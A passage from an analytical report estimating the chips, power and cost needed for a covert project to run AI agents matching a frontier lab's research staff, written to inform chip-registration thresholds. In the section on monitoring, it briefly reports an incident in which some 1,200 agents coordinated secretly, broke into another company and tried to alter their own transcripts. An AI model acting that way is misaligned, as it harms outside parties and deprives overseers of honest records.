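The rough agreement among the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share inputs. Chan and colleagues take their token capacity from Epoch AI's method. Epoch AI's T comes from METR's software tasks, Chan and colleagues' T comes from RE-Bench, which is also METR's, and caseymilkweed uses both studies. If METR's tasks are unusually easy for agents, all three are too low. 01.me presents its revenue, chip and electricity methods as independent, but at least the first two use the same 100 tokens a second per employee. Only AI 2027 builds up from a chip's memory and a model's size, and it still needs a T from another source to convert the result into researchers.

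Chan and colleagues say their estimate holds only if expert-level agents cost about as much to run as today's systems. Epoch AI avoids this assumption by counting only tasks that AI can already do, but anyone who applies its 7 million figure to a whole research staff makes the same assumption. 01.me expects developers to use all efficiency gains for better models until 2027, which would keep the cost of a digital employee flat.

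AI 2027 is the exception, because its first superhuman coder has 10 trillion active parameters, 33 to 200 times as many as Epoch AI guesses for GPT-5. Putting that size into Epoch AI's calculation and changing nothing else cuts Q from 40 million to about 1 million tokens and raises the requirement from 69 to 2,600 H100e per 1,000. AI 2027 forecasts that by the end of 2027 a 2-trillion-parameter model will be far more capable than that first coder, and it would need about 520 H100e per 1,000.

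Nobody knows how large a model has to be to replace a good researcher. In the past, new abilities have needed a lot of compute at first and less later. This suggests that the first agents to replace a good researcher would need more chips than these estimates imply, though a year or two later they might need fewer. Harder work might also take more tokens, which would increase the number of chips needed, as a bigger model would.

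### What Anthropic and OpenAI report running

Two laboratories have published figures about the research agents they use. According to Soni's September 2026 Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the platform as the company's most-used, so the total across all its systems is probably higher.

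Anthropic doesn't say how many tokens or chips this took, but the figures allow a rough estimate. A billion decisions in a month is about one every 80 seconds for each agent. If each decision took 444 output tokens, the median for a turn in SemiAnalysis' coding sessions, the agents wrote about 14 billion tokens a day and needed about 720 H100s. If they instead averaged 16 tokens a second, like the finance agents, they wrote 41 billion tokens a day and needed about 2,100 H100s. Both chip counts are below 0.2% of the 1.19 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. AI 2027 forecasts that a leading company will devote 6% of its chips to research agents in 2027.

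At 2 million tokens per researcher-day, this fleet would supply between 7,000 and 21,000 researcher-equivalents. The frontier laboratories had a combined staff of only around 10,000 in October 2025, yet METR found only about a twofold speed-up at Anthropic. A shortage of chips for experiments may explain part of the gap, but the comparison also suggests that 2 million tokens of everyday agent use produce less than one researcher's day of work, perhaps because people use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped. If so, matching a staff would take more chips than the table indicates.

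OpenAI, which measures agent use in hours and dollars, reported in September 2026 that agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labor in its research organization as of mid-August. At that rate, a research staff of 1,000 to 5,000 would run 3,100 to 15,500 agent-workdays per working day. That is at most about 0.2% of the 7 million workers that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's chips could support a year earlier, since most of those chips serve customers.

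The median researcher used more than $600 of tokens a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 each. These figures imply an average of at least $940 per researcher, or about $300 per agent-workday. OpenAI doesn't break this spending down into tokens. If output tokens were priced like Opus 5.5's and accounted for a fifth of the spending, an agent-workday would use about 3 million output tokens, and 1,000 agent-workdays would occupy 150 H100s. Agents would then be writing over 100 tokens a second, twice the rate of the finance agents while they were active, so the assumed price may be too low or the assumed output share too high.

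Use is much more uneven than the averages suggest. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the top 1% of the company's daily Codex users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, the equivalent of two or three agents running around the clock. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category of OpenAI researchers' agent tokens in January, and technical help and monitoring of training runs had grown notably by August. High-level planning still accounted for a minimal share, so OpenAI's usage is mostly evidence about how much compute it takes to automate engineering.

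## How many accelerators would a covert effort need to match a frontier lab's staff?

Under central assumptions, about 100 H100s can generate the tokens for 1,000 researcher-equivalents, and about 500 can do so for 5,000. A working installation needs roughly a third more chips. The number of chips needed for 1,000 researcher-equivalents ranges from 16 if every assumption is favorable to almost 28,000 if every assumption is unfavorable.

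### Three sets of inputs

In all three cases, N takes the two staff sizes assumed earlier, 1,000 and 5,000. T, R and Q change from case to case.

The favorable case assumes an efficient open model, short histories and full batches. The model resembles Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which has 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. T is 200,000 tokens, between the 100,000 from the finance papers and the 220,000 estimated from *TasteVal*. R is 2, close to the 1.9 calculated for monitoring training runs. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of those assignments, and a review half as long as the attempt gives 1.5 ÷ 0.79. Few kinds of research work are that easy for agents.

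Q for this case comes from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which estimates how many tokens the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6. The estimate uses the same two limits as before, arithmetic and memory bandwidth, but allows for two common techniques. Chunked prefill processes one request's input while the chips generate output for others, using arithmetic units that would mostly be waiting for memory. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass, so reading the weights once can yield several tokens. Speculative decoding roughly triples the generation rate and raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

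Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 of SemiAnalysis' test runs. In the best fit, chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, and lose 5 milliseconds on every step. Without these corrections, the model overestimated the test results fivefold on average. The fitted model still extrapolates, because the totals are based on full racks of 72 chips and the largest test runs used far fewer.

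By memory bandwidth, the 48,000 racks in the estimate equal about 8.25 million H100s, so the worldwide totals convert to output per H100 as follows:

| Input per 1,000 output tokens | Output of all the chips, tokens per second | Output per H100 per day |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 209 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 63 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 5 million |

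The top row looks too high. SemiAnalysis' own test with 8,000-token inputs works out to about 38 million output tokens per H100 per day, though on a larger model and at twice the speed per user. The bottom row is too low for agents because the estimate assumes the chips process all 128,000 input tokens from scratch for every request, whereas nearly all of an agent's input would already be in the cache.

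The middle row suits a favorable case, and Epoch AI also uses 25,000 tokens as the average input of an agent's coding request. We can check the row's estimate against the memory limit. With 4-bit weights, 16 H100s have 780 gigabytes left for caches. Kimi K2.6 stores about 35 kilobytes per token, so a 25,000-token history takes 0.9 gigabytes and about 890 agents fit. The limit is then about 200 million tokens per chip per day, and 30% of that is 60 million. The check and the estimate both use the 30% figure, so the check is only partly independent.

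The central case uses the reference model with 100,000-token histories. T is 500,000 tokens, the figure Chan and colleagues use. R is 4, rounded down from the 4.3 implied by OpenAI's 35% success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Q is 20 million, based on the memory limits and SemiAnalysis' tests of coding agents.

T and R add up to 2 million output tokens per researcher-day, which is in line with what some companies' employees already use. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day by assuming 25 input tokens for each output token. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI, enough for about 5 million output tokens at Claude Opus 4.7 prices. These people use AI to help with their own work, so neither figure measures how many tokens it would take to replace them. Meta's average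 also includes staff who write no code, and Apple's figure is a cap.

In the unfavorable case, the model is much larger, histories are 500,000 tokens long, agents write fast, and most attempts fail. T is 2.5 million, the middle (on a log scale) of the range for GPT-5 in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*. R is 8.5, which assumes that a person stepped in on half of OpenAI's successful tasks and that agents would have failed those tasks without that help.

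To get the unfavorable Q, we start from the reference model, which produces about 4 million tokens per H100 per day with 500,000-token histories. At that rate, writing the 444 tokens of a typical turn takes 9.6 chip-seconds. *My picture of the present in AI* roughly calculates that a model trained with 10^27 operations would have about 1.2 trillion active parameters and at least 5 trillion in total. For such a model, reading the turn's 1,100 new input tokens at 15% of peak speed takes another 8.9 chip-seconds, which halves Q to about 2 million. Running the agents faster nearly halves Q again, to near 1 million, based on the earlier example with 32 H100s, where raising each agent's speed from 42 to 73 tokens a second cut output from 35 to 20 million.

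| | Favorable | Central | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, total and active | 1 trillion, 32 billion | 1 trillion, 50 billion | 5 trillion, 1.2 trillion |
| Average history | 25,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens |
| T | 200,000 | 500,000 | 2.5 million |
| Source of T | *TasteVal* and finance papers | Chan and colleagues | Epoch AI, GPT-5 |
| R | 2 | 4 | 8.5 |
| Source of R | OpenAI, monitoring of training runs | OpenAI, four-to-eight-hour tasks | The same tasks without human help |
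| Q | 60 million | 20 million | 1 million |
| Source of Q | Epoch AI, 25,000-token inputs | Memory limits and SemiAnalysis | Reference model, adjusted for size and speed |
| Tokens a day, N = 1,000 | 1,000 × 200,000 × 2 = 400 million | 1,000 × 500,000 × 4 = 2 billion | 1,000 × 2.5 million × 8.5 = 21.25 billion |
| H100s, N = 1,000 | 400 million ÷ 60 million = 6.7 | 2 billion ÷ 20 million = 100 | 21.25 billion ÷ 1 million = 21,250 |
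| Tokens a day, N = 5,000 | 5,000 × 200,000 × 2 = 2 billion | 5,000 × 500,000 × 4 = 10 billion | 5,000 × 2.5 million × 8.5 = 106.25 billion |
| H100s, N = 5,000 | 2 billion ÷ 60 million = 33 | 10 billion ÷ 20 million = 500 | 106.25 billion ÷ 1 million = 106,250 |

The unfavorable case needs about 3,200 times as many chips as the favorable one. Both extremes are unlikely because each assumes that T, R and Q all err in the same direction, and real errors would probably partly offset each other. The favorable case also assumes work that an open model can nearly always do.

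All of these figures assume that the agents supply 1,000 or 5,000 researcher-days every calendar day, including weekends. Matching the weekly output of human staff who work five days a week would take five sevenths of the chips, or about 71 in the central case.

### What a working installation adds

Dividing the tokens needed by the output per chip gives the number of chips for an average hour in which nothing breaks. In the favorable case that is 6.7 H100s, which is too few in practice. Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits, so they fit on one server with eight H100s but leave only 140 gigabytes for caches. At 30% of the memory limit, that server would generate about 170 million tokens a day, less than half of what 1,000 researcher-equivalents need. Sixteen H100s could generate more than 900 million, so 16 is the smallest sensible installation, more than twice the calculated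 number.

The other cases have the same problem on a larger scale. The central Q assumes groups of about 32 H100s, with each group sharing one copy of the reference model. A 5-trillion-parameter model takes up 5,000 gigabytes in 8 bits, and a group of 128 H100s could hold it and about 200 caches of 25 gigabytes each. Chip counts have to be rounded up to a whole number of groups, which matters a lot for a small fleet and hardly at all for one with thousands of chips.

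The project also needs spare capacity. DeepSeek's public service needed 23% more servers at its peak than on average. A fleet that queues its tasks needs less spare capacity for peaks, but it also needs some for breakdowns, so a 25% allowance for both seems reasonable. In the central case for 1,000 researchers, that means 125 chips, which rounds up to four groups of 32.

One failed server can stop a whole group. If one of the four groups fails, the remaining 96 chips can carry 96% of the average load. The favorable installation for 1,000 researchers has only one group, so a fault in either server would halt all the work until somebody repaired it. Adding a second copy of the model as a backup would raise the count from 16 chips to 32.

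R already includes agents that check whether results are correct, but a project with very few people would probably also want something to monitor the agents' behavior. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

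For this kind of monitoring, AI 2027 assumes a model that reads half of all the tokens and uses a tenth as much compute per token as the model it watches. This increases the number of chips needed by a twentieth, or 5 chips in the central case for 1,000 researchers and 25 for 5,000. The monitors can run on separate eight-chip servers. In the favorable cases, they fit into the capacity left over from rounding up.

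In the central case, matching 1,000 researchers takes 136 chips, with 128 for the agents and 8 for the monitors. Matching 5,000 takes 672, with 640 for the agents and 32 for the monitors. The chip groups for 1,000 researchers can hold 1,248 caches of 5 gigabytes each, but the fleet has 1,450 agents, so about 200 waiting agents' caches would have to be kept in ordinary memory or on disk at any time.

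### Power and cost

Estimates of the power an H100 needs in a data center range from 1 to 1.5 kilowatts. AI 2027 uses 1 kilowatt at peak. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts and 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts per H100e, but part of that fleet was newer chips that do more work per watt. *My picture of the present in AI* equates 300 megawatts with 200,000 H100s, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

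AI 2027 puts the cost of owning an H100 at $40,000. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* states that an H100 delivers 2.2 × 10^10 16-bit operations a second per dollar. The chip performs about 990 trillion a second, which implies a price of $45,000. The table uses the lower price, and the higher one would add an eighth to each total.

| Case | Researcher-equivalents | H100s for the average load | H100s installed | Power | Hardware cost |
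|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 1,000 | 7 | 16 | 16 to 24 kW | $0.6 million |
| Favorable | 5,000 | 33 | 48 | 48 to 72 kW | $1.9 million |
| Central | 1,000 | 100 | 136 | 140 to 200 kW | $5.4 million |
| Central | 5,000 | 500 | 672 | 670 to 1,000 kW | $27 million |
| Unfavorable | 1,000 | 21,250 | 27,700 | 28 to 42 MW | $1.1 billion |
| Unfavorable | 5,000 | 106,250 | 138,000 | 140 to 210 MW | $5.5 billion |

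In the central estimate, an installation equivalent to 1,000 researchers would use about as much electricity as 110 to 160 average American homes, and its hardware would cost about $5,400 per researcher-equivalent. In the unfavorable case, that cost would rise to about $1.1 million, so replacing people with agents would no longer be cheap.

Newer chips reduce both totals. A B200 has 2.4 times the H100's memory bandwidth, and AI 2027 puts its cost at $50,000 and its power draw at 1.7 kilowatts. Measured by bandwidth, 57 B200s could replace the 136 H100s, and they would cost about $2.9 million and draw about 97 kilowatts. A fleet this small might not get the full savings, because it would again have to round up to whole groups. None of these totals includes the chips for the agents' experiments, which may well need more hardware than the agents do.

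### Why the published conversions differ

The published estimates can be split into the same three inputs, except for caseymilkweed's, which is based on prices. The last column shows H100e per 1,000 researcher-equivalents, excluding spare capacity.

| Estimate | T | R | Q | H100e per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable case | 200,000 | 2 | 60 million | 7 |
| Chan and colleagues | 500,000 | 1 | 21 million | 24 |
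| AI 2027, early 2027 | 500,000 | 1 | 15 million | 34 |
| Epoch AI | 2.7 million | 1 | 40 million | 69 |
| Central case | 500,000 | 4 | 20 million | 100 |
| 01.me | 2.9 million | 1 | 16 million | 180 |
| Unfavorable case | 2.5 million | 8.5 | 1 million | 21,250 |

The central case is four times as high as Chan and colleagues' estimate, almost entirely because of the retry factor, R. With R set to 1, the central case would need 25 H100s per 1,000 researchers, against their 24. This agreement is only weak evidence that either figure is right, because both use the same T. The values of Q do come from different sources, since Chan and colleagues divide a company's total token output by its number of chips, while the central case uses memory limits and benchmarks.

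Epoch AI's T is more than five times the central value, but its Q is twice the central value and it includes no retries. With an R of 4, its calculation would give about 280 H100e per 1,000 workers, nearly three times the central case. 01.me's T is large because it assumes an employee is equivalent to 100 tokens a second.

No published conversion comes near the unfavorable case, so the closest comparison has to be assembled. Putting AI 2027's model with 10 trillion active parameters into Epoch AI's calculation gave 2,600 H100e per 1,000, and an R of 8.5 would raise that to about 22,000. This total is close to the unfavorable case mostly by luck, since it assumes an enormous model, while the unfavorable case combines a smaller one with long histories and fast agents. But it shows that a very large model and a high failure rate are enough to bring the total above 20,000.

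AI 2027 also estimates how much its leading company's staff used AI in 2024. In that estimate, 1,000 H100s generated 250 billion tokens over the year for 1,000 employees, with a 2-trillion-parameter model. That comes to about 0.7 million tokens per chip per day, slightly below the unfavorable Q. However, at two operations per parameter per token, the forecast's budget of 2 × 10^25 operations would be enough for 5 trillion tokens, 20 times as many.

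A comparison based on prices casts more doubt on the central figure. OpenAI's reported token spending works out to about $300 per agent-workday at list prices, and an H100 rents for about $60 a day. If list prices covered only the cost of the chips, an agent-workday would occupy five H100s for a full day, and running 1,000 agent-workdays a day would take 5,000 H100s, 50 times the central figure.

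That is an upper bound, since list prices include the developer's margin, but margin alone is unlikely to explain a fiftyfold gap. A project that needed models like OpenAI's would probably need more than 100 chips per 1,000 researchers, perhaps several times more.

Actual use also changes quickly. Tunguz (2026), an investor who analyzed the same figures, notes that the median OpenAI researcher's daily token bill rose about 40-fold in under five months, from $14 in late March. The median researcher's output probably rose far less. Dividing a laboratory's token use by its head count therefore gives a T × R that depends heavily on the month.

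### The totals beside four yardsticks

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft that Scher's analysis starts from, would require owners to register larger groups of AI chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) sets the threshold at more than 16 H100e of computing speed or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, which is what 16 H100s hold. The favorable installation for 1,000 researchers is exactly at that threshold, the central one is 8.5 times as large, and the unfavorable one is about 1,700 times as large. The draft agreement describes the 16-chip threshold as plausibly sufficient when combined with a ban on research, but allows for lowering it, for example to 8 H100e.

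Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the group behind AI 2027 published in July. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly and track down nearly all existing chips. In one branch, a covert project has about 500,000 H100e. That is roughly 3,700 times the installation needed for 1,000 researchers in the central case, and 3.6 times the one needed for 5,000 in the unfavorable case.

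Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The central installation for 5,000 researchers equals about 0.1% of that median, and the unfavorable one equals just under half of the low estimate.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate about 500 million tokens a second, even if they had to process 128,000 new input tokens for every 1,000 they generated. The central case for 1,000 researchers needs about 23,000 tokens a second, roughly 1/22,000 of that.

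## Which assumptions change the answer most?

The number of tokens an agent uses to do a researcher's day of work, T, changes the answer most. The central case needs 100 H100s for 1,000 researcher-equivalents, but varying T alone across the range consistent with the evidence gives anywhere from 20 to 1,000 H100s. The length of the agents' histories has the next largest effect, changing the number of chips 14-fold.

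### One input at a time

Each row of the table changes one input and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input | Range | H100s, low | H100s, high | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 100,000 to 5 million tokens | 20 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Average history | 25,000 to 500,000 tokens | 36 | 500 | 14 |
| Active parameters | 32 billion to 1.2 trillion | 93 | 560 | 6 |
| Utilization, counting output only | 2% down to 0.4% of peak speed | 57 | 286 | 5 |
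| R | 2 to 8.5 | 50 | 213 | 4.3 |
| Agent speed | 50 to 200 tokens a second | 100 | 300 | 3 |
| Parallel-work exponent λ | 1.40 down to 0.75 | 90 | 113 | 1.3 |

The range for T is wide because different logs give different averages. Random variation between runs matters much less. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of 500 software tasks. Two runs on the same task could differ up to 30-fold in total tokens, but the most expensive run typically used only about twice as many as the cheapest. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* puts the typical spread at a factor of 1.34, meaning that about two thirds of runs cost between 0.75 and 1.34 times the median. Variation of that size would change the daily total by less than 1% in a fleet that makes thousands of attempts a day.

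The effects of model choice and task mix don't average out. On the same tasks, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5. Human time was also a weak guide to token use. Bai and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.32 between the tokens agents used and experts' difficulty ratings, which are based on working time. About 11% of the tasks rated at more than an hour took fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. Any T derived from human hours therefore depends on which tasks were timed.

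With short histories, 25 chips would have enough memory, but the arithmetic still takes 36. In the central case, a typical turn takes 1.9 chip-seconds, about 0.4 for reading new input and the rest for writing. With a model of 1.2 trillion active parameters, reading takes 8.9 chip-seconds and writing 1.8, so the fleet grows 5.6-fold. With 300 billion active parameters, the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, the fleet would only about double.

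The utilization row corresponds to a Q of 35 million down to 7 million tokens per H100 per day. Two other measurements fall close to that range. *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026) reports that, in a benchmark of coding agents, a GB300 could serve 57.5 agents at 20 tokens a second each. After dividing by 2.4 for memory bandwidth, that would be about 41 million tokens a day per H100 if the agents never paused, or about 13 million if they wrote only a third of the time, like the agents in the finance study. Wccftech's *Here's how NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra is dominating long context DeepSeek workloads* relays a peak of 226 tokens a second per GB300 on long texts, which works out to 8 million a day per H100 if the figure counts only output.

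How many more chips a higher speed requires depends heavily on the test. Morph's *InferenceX, explained*, a vendor's summary of SemiAnalysis data, reports that for Kimi K3 on recorded coding sessions, raising the speed per user from 50 to 200 tokens a second cut each B300's throughput from 6,083 to 2,027 tokens a second. Both counts probably include input tokens, but their ratio should still hold. SemiAnalysis reports that in another configuration, going from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut throughput roughly 30-fold, so work that needed 100 chips would need 3,000. The operator chooses the speed, so this row describes a decision more than an uncertainty.

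λ matters little because the fleet has only about 1,450 agents, not many more than the staff it matches. At λ = ¾ it needs 13% more agents to make up for duplicated work, and at 1.40 it needs 10% fewer. λ would matter much more to a project that wanted ten times the staff's rate of progress, which would take about 5 times as many agents at 1.40 and 22 times as many at ¾.

Neither value is well established. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that past data make it hard to distinguish duplicated effort from ideas getting harder to find. Assuming λ = ¾ instead of 1 lowers its estimate of how quickly ideas get harder from 3.1 to 2.4. The penalty also depends on how the agents are organized. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents with specialized roles and shared findings wrote GPU programs with 1.9% to 27.5% lower latency than those written by agents exploring independently.

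### Combining the ranges

Logarithms make it easier to combine the ranges, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

**log(accelerators) = log N + log T + log R − log Q**

On a base-10 log scale, a 50-fold range is about 1.70 wide and a tenfold range is 1 wide. If errors in all three inputs always pushed the answer in the same direction, the widths would add. If the errors are independent, they often partly cancel, as when a high T coincides with a low R or a high Q, so the squares of the widths add instead.

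If each input is log-normal (its logarithm follows a bell curve) and each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the median is the square root of the product of the range's low and high ends. The 90% figure is a judgment, because none of the ranges comes from a random sample.

| Input | 90% range | Median | Width, log₁₀(high ÷ low) | Width squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 100,000 to 5 million | 707,000 | 1.70 | 2.89 |
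| R | 2 to 8.5 | 4.1 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Q | 7 million to 35 million | 15.7 million | 0.70 | 0.49 |

The median count is 1,000 × 707,000 × 4.1 ÷ 15.7 million, or about 185 H100s. The squared widths of the input ranges, measured in powers of ten, add up to 3.77, so the 90% interval is √3.77, or about 1.94, powers of ten wide. Half of that lies on each side of the median, and 10^0.97 is about 9.3, so the interval runs from 185 ÷ 9.3 to 185 × 9.3, or roughly 20 to 1,700 H100s. The median is higher than the central case's 100 H100s mainly because the range for T extends further above 500,000 than below it.

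This interval applies to a project that runs something like the reference model with 100,000-token histories. Someone who knew neither the model nor the history length would have to add those two rows as well. The squares would add up to 5.68, the median would rise to about 570, and the interval would run from about 36 to 8,900.

The first interval spans a factor of about 87 and the second a factor of about 240. Epoch AI's interval for the number of OpenAI's digital workers, 400,000 to 300 million, spans a factor of 750. Epoch AI's stated ranges for GPT-5's size, its utilization and its tokens per task are sixfold, sixfold and tenfold, and combining them in the same way gives a factor of only about 31. Its wider interval presumably also reflects doubt about whether tokens used on METR's tasks are the right measure of human work. The first two intervals leave out most of that doubt, so they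 are probably too narrow.

### Inputs that move together

The calculation assumes that the errors in T, R and Q are unrelated, which isn't quite true.

Raising T may lower R, because more thinking can prevent failures, as it did for Kimi K3 on one coding task.

Bai and colleagues compared the 230 tasks that all eight models solved with the 100 that none did. The models generally used more tokens on the unsolved tasks, from under 500,000 extra for GPT-5 to around 2 million extra for Kimi-K2. They don't seem to recognize when they can't solve a task and stop. When Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a task by cost, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then leveled off. In the expensive runs, the models kept reopening and re-editing the same files.

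The interval narrows or widens depending on which link is stronger. A correlation of −0.5 between T and R would narrow it to about 28 to 1,200 H100s, while a correlation of +0.5 would widen it to about 15 to 2,300. A covert project that gave its agents a fixed set of routine tasks could tune their thinking and get a negative correlation. One that kept giving them harder work would probably get a positive correlation.

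Model size also affects R, because small models fail more often. The smallest model in the table would save only 7% of the chips, and a drop in its success rate from 35% to 32% would cancel that saving. The favorable case's combination of a small model and an R of 2 is therefore unlikely for most research.

Long histories and fast agents both require small batches, so their effects on total output overlap. With 500,000-token histories, the reference model on 32 H100s has room for only 62 agents. Halving that batch makes each agent about 1.8 times as fast and reduces total output by only about 9%, because the chips spend most of each pass reading caches and a small batch needs fewer of the model's experts. With 100,000-token histories, halving the batch makes each agent only 1.4 times as fast and reduces total output by about 28%. A much larger model benefits less from this overlap, since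 its weights take up more of each pass.

Cutting the history can raise T. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a test in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns working out what was missing and reading it again. It also cites a comparison in which the cost of a finished software feature varied 2.5-fold depending on the program that controlled the agent, with the same model and review. A poor control program could therefore cancel much of the gain from a better chip or model.

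### Two years ahead

If the work stays the same, the threefold yearly efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues found would shrink the central case's fleet to 11 H100s in two years. The supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper uses a faster rate for training, with efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, and suggests that the efficiency of running models may be growing even faster. At the training rate, efficiency would rise 40-fold in two years, and the fleet would shrink to 2.5 H100s. A model with 1 trillion parameters doesn't fit on so few chips even at 4 bits, so the fleet could get that small only if a much smaller model could do the same work.

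*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains why better models alone wouldn't produce this saving. In its growth model, efficiency gains act like population growth because they let the same chips run more automated researchers. Capability gains raise the limit on what automated research can achieve but add no labor. For a covert project, a more capable model mainly widens the range of tasks that count towards N, though it would also lower R by failing less often.

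The other view is that developers will use the savings for larger models and harder tasks. If they use all the savings this way, the fleet stays at 100 H100s. It could also grow. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of running the best available models on benchmarks was rising at least threefold a year. If the fleet grew threefold a year, it would reach 900 H100s in two years.

| What happens to the efficiency gains | H100s now | In one year | In two years |
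|---|---|---|---|
| They shrink the fleet, and the work stays the same | 100 | 33 | 11 |
| Harder work and larger models use them up | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Costs rise threefold a year, as for the best models | 100 | 300 | 900 |

AI 2027 forecasts growth first and then shrinkage, as smaller models replace the first very large ones during 2027. The first row applies if a covert project aims to match what a laboratory's staff can do today, which is the easier goal. One of the other two rows applies if it aims to keep up with a laboratory that is itself using better agents.

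New chips change the physical size of the fleet more than they change these counts. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin racks deliver up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300 racks on coding-agent sessions, at 160 tokens a second per user. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed Nvidia's own measurement. Older chips also do badly at that speed, so a fleet of slower agents would presumably gain less.

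### The most useful measurement

T accounts for 77% of the squared width of the first interval on a log10 scale (2.89 of 3.77). Knowing R exactly would narrow the interval only from 20–1,700 to about 22–1,500, and knowing Q exactly would help about as little. Cutting the uncertainty in T from 50-fold to fivefold would narrow the interval to about 50–700.

To measure T × R directly, someone would have to give the same research tasks to people and to current agents, time the people, and count every output token the agents generate, including hidden reasoning and the work of helper agents. Independent reviewers who didn't know which results came from agents would decide which ones to accept. Nobody would then have to guess how T and R are correlated. Jaffe and Sherburn already have the human hours and the Researcher's output tokens. Most of what's missing is the token count for the Coder and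 the other agents.

Laboratories could do this more cheaply with their own logs, as long as they recorded how long the same kind of work took their staff before agents did it. The tasks would have to resemble a laboratory's everyday work, because a precise T for short software problems would not reduce the main uncertainty. Trammell's proposed experiment with increasingly large groups of agents would barely narrow the estimate for matching a staff of 1,000, but it would be the more useful of the two experiments for a project trying to outpace the laboratory.

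## How much hardware do the agents' experiments need?

The chip counts so far leave out the agents' experiments. In the projects with usable records, those experiments took several times as much chip time as running the agents did.

### Four agents and 32 GPUs

The most complete record comes from Athanor, whose four Claude Opus 5.5 agents worked for 104 hours. Zhou and colleagues gave each agent a server with eight GPUs, each with as much memory as an H100. The agents started from a raw model with 4 billion parameters and could train it only on public data, problems they generated and the output of their own models. They raised its average score on six kinds of task, including mathematics and code, from 15.9 to 67.3. The developer's own finished version scored 66.5. On questions the agents never saw, their model scored 48.2 and the developer's scored 47.9.

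The agents spent 15 of the campaign's roughly 416 agent-hours (3.6%) reasoning, and 87% waiting for jobs to finish. Those jobs held the GPUs for 3,086 of the 3,315 available GPU-hours. Training took 54% of the available hours, evaluation 22%, and generating text to train on 17%. GPUs spent less than 1% of the time idle while an agent made a decision, so faster agents would have had almost no free hardware to use.

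At $3.49 per GPU-hour, a typical rental price, the experiments cost about $10,800. The agents' use of Claude cost $1,074 at list prices, about a tenth as much. Returns fell steeply, with the last six points of improvement costing about $8,000.

The gap in chip time is probably wider. At Opus 5.5's list prices, the 4.5 billion cached tokens that the agents read cost $900 of their $1,074 bill and the 29.8 million new ones about $120, which leaves enough for just under 3 million output tokens. An H100 running the reference model with histories that long writes about 4 million tokens a day, so the agents' work would have taken around 20 H100-hours, including the reading. The experiments took about 150 times as long. Opus 5.5 may be much larger than the reference model, but $1,074 would rent only about 310 GPU-hours, so unless Anthropic sells tokens below cost, the experiments used at least ten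 times as much hardware as the agents.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a slower project, in which a single agent designed an image-recognition model over about ten weeks. The agent tested roughly a hundred ideas, one at a time, in about 150 training jobs. These used around 2,400 GPU-hours on several generations of chips, an average of 1.4 GPUs running around the clock. If the agent had written 50 tokens a second continuously for all ten weeks, it would have produced about 300 million tokens, which would take about 360 H100-hours at the central rate. Running the agent took much less than that, because it stopped after submitting each job and waited for the result.

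The experiments in each *TasteVal* run took 40 H100-hours. The reference model could have written the run's output tokens in about 11 H100-hours, even if the whole $182 spent on model use had paid for output tokens. The experiments therefore needed more GPU time than the model would have, although they cost only $100 per run.

### How a leading company might divide its chips

AI 2027 forecasts how a leading AI company will split its computing power, and expects experiments to pull further ahead as agents take over the research:

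| Share of the company's chips | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running research agents | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Experiment chips per agent chip | 4 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 5.8 |

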